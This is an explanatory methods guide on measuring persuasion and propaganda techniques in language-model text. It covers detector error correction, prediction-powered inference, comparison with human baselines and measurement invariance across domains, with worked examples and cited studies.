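A technique rubric suits an evaluator who must score a lot of text cheaply and wants to see which techniques produced each score. Building one takes nine steps, from naming the construct to testing the score on readers. The order matters because later steps can't fix mistakes made in earlier ones. No statistical correction can recover a technique that the rubric leaves out, or separate topic from genre if every health text is a leaflet and every political text is a speech.

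### Name the construct, then choose the labels

The evaluator should first state whether the score is meant to measure technique use, manipulation or persuasive effect, because accurate labels alone can support only a claim about technique use. To support a claim about manipulation, someone also has to check the facts and judge whether each use was fair.

Annotators can test whether a technique label indicates manipulation by marking a sample of the labelled spans as fair or unfair. Suppose 80% of the appeals to fear in health text are accurate warnings, compared with 20% in politics. Then the number of appeals to fear doesn't measure manipulation in health text, even if annotators agree closely on what an appeal to fear is.

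The 23 techniques are a sensible starting set of labels because existing corpora and detectors use them. The evaluator must add methods that models rely on but the list lacks, such as sound evidence, framing, encouragement and rapport, as well as invented or misattributed evidence. Accurate and invented evidence need separate labels so that a manipulation score can count the invented evidence alone. The evaluator can reasonably merge two labels that annotators can't tell apart, but shouldn't drop a label only because it is rare.

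To test how well the list of techniques covers each domain, annotators can read a sample of model text from each one before they see the list, and highlight everything that seems to push the reader towards a view. They then try to match each highlight to a label. If 10% of the highlights in politics and 45% in health fit no label, a low health score may only mean that the list suits politics better.

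### Fix the prompts, length and genre

Every model should get the same request in every domain, such as a 300-word opinion article for a general reader on one side of an issue. Each domain needs several issues and at least two genres, perhaps an opinion article and an explainer, so that the evaluator can compare domains within a genre. It also helps to use one prompt that asks for persuasion and one that doesn't, because a model's writing when told to be passionate is a poor guide to its ordinary answers.

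Requiring texts to be the same length prevents longer ones from getting more labels just because they are longer. But models persuade partly by writing more, at least in conversation, so the evaluator should also let them write at their natural length and report labels both per text and per hundred words. The evaluator should report refusals separately instead of averaging them in as zeros.

If genre or length causes a difference between domains, the difference will shrink or reverse when the evaluator compares only texts of one genre, such as explainers, or only texts of similar length. Leaving out one issue at a time will show whether a domain's score depends on a single heated topic.

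### Hand-label a sample from every domain

A detector's accuracy on news doesn't carry over to other text, so people have to label some of the models' output in each domain. The sample should be random and include every model in the comparison. Two annotators should label each text separately, without knowing which model wrote it or what the detector found, and a third person should settle disagreements. If annotators agree much less on health texts than on political ones, a better detector won't solve the problem, because it lies in the human labels.

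The closest real test of how many labels this takes used human values, such as security and achievement, rather than propaganda techniques. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) compared a classifier's counts with expert labels for 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine original languages. Like technique labels, the value labels are numerous, uneven in frequency and hard to agree on (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486 before curators reviewed them).

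Corrected estimates beat the classifier's raw counts on the clearest differences between languages when there were about 22 annotated documents per language, but did worse when there were about six. About 20 annotated documents per domain is therefore a plausible minimum for common techniques, but rare ones need many more.

### Choose the detector by its counts

F1, which researchers usually use to choose a detector, can be a poor guide to how accurately the detector counts. Yeste and Rosso's classifier gives each sentence a probability for each value, and a threshold turns the probability into a label. The classifier found 39% too few values with the default threshold and 28% too many with the threshold that gave the best macro-F1. When Yeste and Rosso instead set each value's threshold so that the classifier assigned that value as often as the annotators had, the total came within 1% of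 the correct figure and macro-F1 hardly changed.

That fix worked for the corpus as a whole, but the totals for single languages were still wrong by 16.5% on average. An evaluator should therefore check a detector's totals separately in each domain.

The evaluator should also choose the detector, prompt and threshold before seeing any comparison between models. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 social science annotation tasks with many combinations of models and settings. The automatic labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion in 31% to 50% of cases, even with highly capable models. An evaluator free to try several prompts could therefore find one that makes almost any model look restrained. If a second reasonable detector ranks the models differently, the result depends on the detector.

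### How to prompt a model with the taxonomy

When the detector is a language model, the evaluator has to decide how much of the taxonomy to put in the prompt and whether to ask about everything at once. *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) compared several options on the 536 English articles from SemEval-2023. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each of the six families of techniques appeared in an article. The table gives micro-F1 averaged over the families and the models.

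| Questions | Definitions in the prompt | Micro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six families in one prompt | Families and their techniques | 0.704 |
| All six families in one prompt | Families only | 0.682 |
| A separate prompt for each family | That family and its techniques | 0.652 |
| A separate prompt for each family | That family only | 0.632 |
| A separate prompt for each family | All six families | 0.620 |

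The single detailed prompt did best, and it is also cheaper than six separate ones. In another set of averages, it scored 0.722, compared with 0.664 for a prompt that only named the families, so including definitions helped somewhat.

Nearly three-quarters of the gap between the single detailed prompt and the separate detailed ones comes from the distraction family, where the single prompt scored 0.708 and the separate prompts scored 0.481. A model asked only about distraction may find it too often. GPT-4.1-mini behaved similarly when researchers asked it about 25 techniques one at a time. However, results varied a lot across the five models, and separate prompts did slightly better for the justification family.

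These scores are for finding a family anywhere in an article, which is much easier than counting techniques. The paper's best-known result, an improvement of about 15%, is for a different task, deciding whether a text is disinformation. PCoT improves this decision by having the model first analyse the persuasion in the text. An evaluator should start with a single detailed prompt but test it against hand labels from each domain, especially with newer models.

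### Correct the detector's error

Even the best available detector will miscount some techniques. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed studies that used trained text classifiers and found that 85% reported accuracy figures such as precision or recall, but only 19% stated that misclassified texts might introduce measurement error.

The standard correction needs two figures from the hand-labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of sentences containing a technique that the detector flags, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of sentences without the technique that it correctly leaves alone. Then:

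true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), which is the score that text with no techniques would get, from the observed rate. The denominator is how much the observed rate rises when the true rate goes from 0% to 100%, so dividing by it restores the proper scale. The formula is the earlier equation for the share of flagged sentences, solved for the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

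Suppose a detector flags 20% of a model's sentences in both politics and health, but is less accurate in health:

| | Politics | Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Calculation | (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) | (0.20 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.85 − 1) |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 11% |

In 1,000 political sentences, the detector misses 40 that contain a technique and wrongly flags 40 that don't, so the errors cancel out in the total and the correction changes nothing. Of 1,000 health sentences, 111 contain a technique. The detector finds 67 of them and wrongly flags 133 others, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

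### When the correction fails

Using one domain's error rates for another would hide this difference, since the political error rates would leave the observed 20% in health unchanged. Shared error rates can also exaggerate differences. In the experts' labels, one value (universal concern for others) appeared 10.2 percentage points more often in manifestos than in news. After Yeste and Rosso corrected both genres with the same error rates, the difference became 30.4 points. The classifier found the value more often in manifestos and also raised more false alarms there, and the correction counted both effects as real differences in content.

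Different models need their own hand labels for the same reason. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the formula put it 33 points behind when the same error rates were used for both. The formula's denominator was only 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for every model, along with the difference between models and a confidence interval for each.

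One easily seen failure is a negative corrected rate, which occurs when the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. This happened to three of four results for one dataset in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where the specificity was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes setting negative results to zero, which gives a possible value but hides the problem unless researchers also report the original figure.

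An observed rate of zero can hide a detector's failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if a detector flagged nothing, no formula can recover what it missed. The paper also warns against combining a sensitivity measured on one unit of text with a rate measured on another. For example, a detector that flags 90% of the articles containing an appeal to fear may catch a much smaller share of the individual sentences that contain one.

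False alarms matter most when a technique is rare. If 1% of sentences contain a straw man, six of every seven flags will be wrong even with a detector as accurate as the one in the politics example. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rule-breaking posts.

### Combine a few hand labels with many automatic ones

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, uses the hand labels to measure the detector's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for any kind of machine prediction. For technique rates, the simplest version is:

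estimate = detector's rate on the unlabelled text + (human rate − detector's rate on the hand-labelled sample)

Suppose the detector flags 20% of 10,000 health sentences. In a separate random sample of 200, it flags 21% and the annotators flag 12%. The estimate is 20% + (12% − 21%) = 11%.

The equation above can be refined by giving the detector a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate uses only the hand labels, and at 1, the equation is unchanged. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is correct on average at any fixed weight, even if the detector is biased, and the best weight makes it at least as precise as hand labels alone. For the invented detector, the best weights are about 0.74 in politics and 0.27 in health, where it is less reliable.

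The choice of method matters a lot when hand labels are scarce. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the invented case, with 200 hand-labelled sentences per domain and 10,000 others labelled only by the detector.

| Method | Politics (true rate 20%) | Health (true rate 11%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±4.4 points |
| Correction formula | ±5.0 points | ±11.7 points |
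| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±3.7 points | ±4.1 points |

In health, using the formula with this weak detector is much worse than ignoring the detector. With the formula, the nine-point gap between the domains could easily be due to chance, while the prediction-powered estimates would establish that politics is higher. These margins treat sentences as independent, but sentences from the same article tend to be alike. An evaluator should therefore calculate real margins by repeatedly resampling whole articles, and should expect them to be wider.

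The same problem appears in real data. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected result to beat hand labels alone. When Yeste and Rosso used the formula with separate error rates for manifestos and news, they detected none of the nine clear differences between the genres. Prediction-powered estimates detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, while simple counts with matched thresholds detected 49%.

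The older formula still has the advantage of working even when techniques are more or less common in the hand-labelled sample than in the text being scored, provided the detector's error rates are the same in both. The evaluator could therefore collect extra examples of straw man arguments to measure the detector's sensitivity to them. Basic prediction-powered inference needs a representative sample, which may contain hardly any straw man arguments.

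*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with design-based supervised learning. The evaluator can choose some texts for hand-labelling more often than others, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The evaluator then weights each correction by the inverse of that chance. If people check half the sentences that a detector flags as straw men and one in fifty of the rest, an error found in the second group counts 25 times as much as one in the first. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a similar approach in which people label the texts on which a language model is least confident.

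These methods matter even for accurate detectors. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true answer only 40% of the time, because the errors were not random.

All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for propaganda techniques. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a layer of expert review. Ordinary annotators label a sample, and an expert decides the correct labels for a random part of it, perhaps most of the disagreements and a few of the agreements. The expert's decisions correct the annotators' labels, which in turn correct the detector's. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert-checked labels, when the ordinary annotators' labels were informative.

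The method still treats the expert's decision as correct. If two experts would decide the same cases differently, the corrected rate depends on which expert the evaluator hired.

### Compare the models with people

A corrected rate shows how often a model uses a technique, but not whether that is unusual for the topic. In the PCoT study, the five models found at least one family of techniques in 92% of disinformation texts, but also in 72% of credible ones. Calls to action and justification, which includes citing authorities, were about equally common in both. A technique rate should therefore not be compared with zero, even for honest writing.

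The evaluator needs human texts on the same topics, in the same genre and at a similar length, ideally from writers who followed the same instructions as the models. People should hand-label some of these texts too, because a detector may make different errors on human and machine prose. Suppose that, after correction, human texts contain techniques in 10% of political sentences and 5% of health sentences:

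| Score | Politics | Health | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed rate | 20% | 20% | No difference |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 11% | Politics is higher |
| Corrected rate ÷ human rate | 2.0 | 2.2 | Health is slightly higher |

The three scores lead to different conclusions about the same texts. The observed rate is misleading. The corrected rate measures how often a reader will meet a technique, and the ratio measures how far the model departs from ordinary writing.

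The ratios are too close to rank, because even if the human rates were exact, the prediction-powered margins would put the ratio between 1.6 and 2.4 in politics and between 1.4 and 3.0 in health. A badly chosen baseline would distort the ratios more. If the human health texts were campaign articles with a rate of 15% instead of leaflets with 5%, the model would seem to use techniques at only 0.7 times the human rate. An evaluator can detect this problem by comparing the model with two sets of human texts and checking whether the conclusion holds for both.

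### Report a profile before any total

The main result should be a table showing the corrected rate of each technique in each domain and genre, with its margin of error and the human rate. Where a technique is too rare or the detector too weak, the table should give the hand-labelled rate or leave the cell blank. Readers can then see, for example, that one model appeals to fear more often while another uses more flattery, a difference that would be lost in a single number.

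Fixed weights can reverse the ranking of models from one topic to another. The evaluator should therefore test the total score by recalculating it with equal weights, with loaded language excluded, and with each technique family counted only once per text. If the order of the models changes, the total reflects the weighting more than the texts, and only the technique profile is worth publishing.

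### Check the score against readers

Before calling the result a persuasiveness score, the evaluator has to show that it predicts belief change in at least some of the domains, using the randomised test of many messages described earlier for criterion validity.

Suppose a study tests 100 health messages on 60 readers each, which requires 6,000 people plus the control group. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, each message's measured effect will have a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of two points, this noise will reduce a true correlation of 0.5 between score and effect to an observed correlation of about 0.31. The study would probably still detect it. A correlation near zero would mean that the score had failed in that domain, or that any relationship was too weak to be useful.

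The score should also predict effects better than simple measures such as length. A stricter test is to estimate the relationship between score and effects in two domains and use it to predict effects in a third. If those predictions fail, the evaluator has no good reason to trust the score in domains without reader data.

### Test whether the score means the same everywhere

Correcting the detector's errors doesn't establish measurement invariance. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (Ikram and Haig, 2026) explains why for sentiment comparisons across social-media sites. People may express the same opinion more harshly on one site than on another. Human coders read the same harsh words as the classifier, so correcting the classifier to match the coders leaves that difference in place. Likewise, perfect human labels would still show more appeals to fear in health writing if health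 writers conventionally mention danger.

Ikram and Haig simulated four such sites with identical underlying opinion. An index that used each site's scores without adjustment had the wrong sign on about 14 of 60 days. An index that adjusted for the known differences between sites had the wrong sign on fewer than one day. The researchers chose the settings to illustrate the problem, so the figures don't estimate how often real studies go wrong.

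Psychometricians test for such differences one question at a time, as when they choose anchor items for an exam. A question that fails the test shows differential item functioning. For techniques, the evaluator would compare texts from two domains that had the same measured effect on readers:

log-odds that a text contains the technique = *a* + *b* × effect + *c* × domain + *d* × effect × domain

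Here domain is 0 for politics and 1 for health. If *c* differs from zero, the technique has a different baseline in health, and if *d* differs from zero, its link with persuasive effect is stronger or weaker there. If appeals to fear appeared in 60% of health texts that move opinion by five points and 25% of political texts with the same effect, the difference in baseline would be large, and the evaluator should not use the technique to compare the two domains.

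The usual version of the test matches people on their total score instead of an outside measure. *Improving olfactory assessment*, for instance, describes matching men and women on their total score in a smell test before comparing their answers to each of its 16 items. Matching texts on total technique score would reveal a technique that behaves differently from the rest, but it would miss a convention that raises every technique's score in one domain. The evaluator therefore needs data from readers. The data have to be reasonably precise, because noise in the measured effects can create a false difference in baseline between domains if one domain's texts are more persuasive on average.

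With 23 techniques and several pairs of domains, the evaluator also has to correct for the number of tests, and many techniques may still fail. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied this kind of test to maths questions for language models. Depending on the language, between 34% and 63% of the 187 questions tested behaved differently from their English versions. Techniques may vary even more across domains, because an appeal to authority can function quite differently in a clinic and a parliament, whereas a translated maths problem keeps the same answer.

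Invariance also comes in levels, which *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* sets out for a depression questionnaire. Applied to techniques, they determine what an evaluator can compare:

| Level | What must match across domains | What the evaluator can compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which techniques indicate persuasiveness | Nothing across domains yet |
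| Metric | Also how steeply each technique rises with persuasiveness | The gap between two models in health with their gap in politics |
| Scalar | Also each technique's baseline | A model's score in health with its score in politics |

Scores often pass the second level and fail the third. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* found matching slopes but different baselines in questionnaires given to Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, and so advised caution in comparing the groups' averages. If a technique rubric's slopes also differed between domains, the evaluator would have to rank the models separately within each domain.
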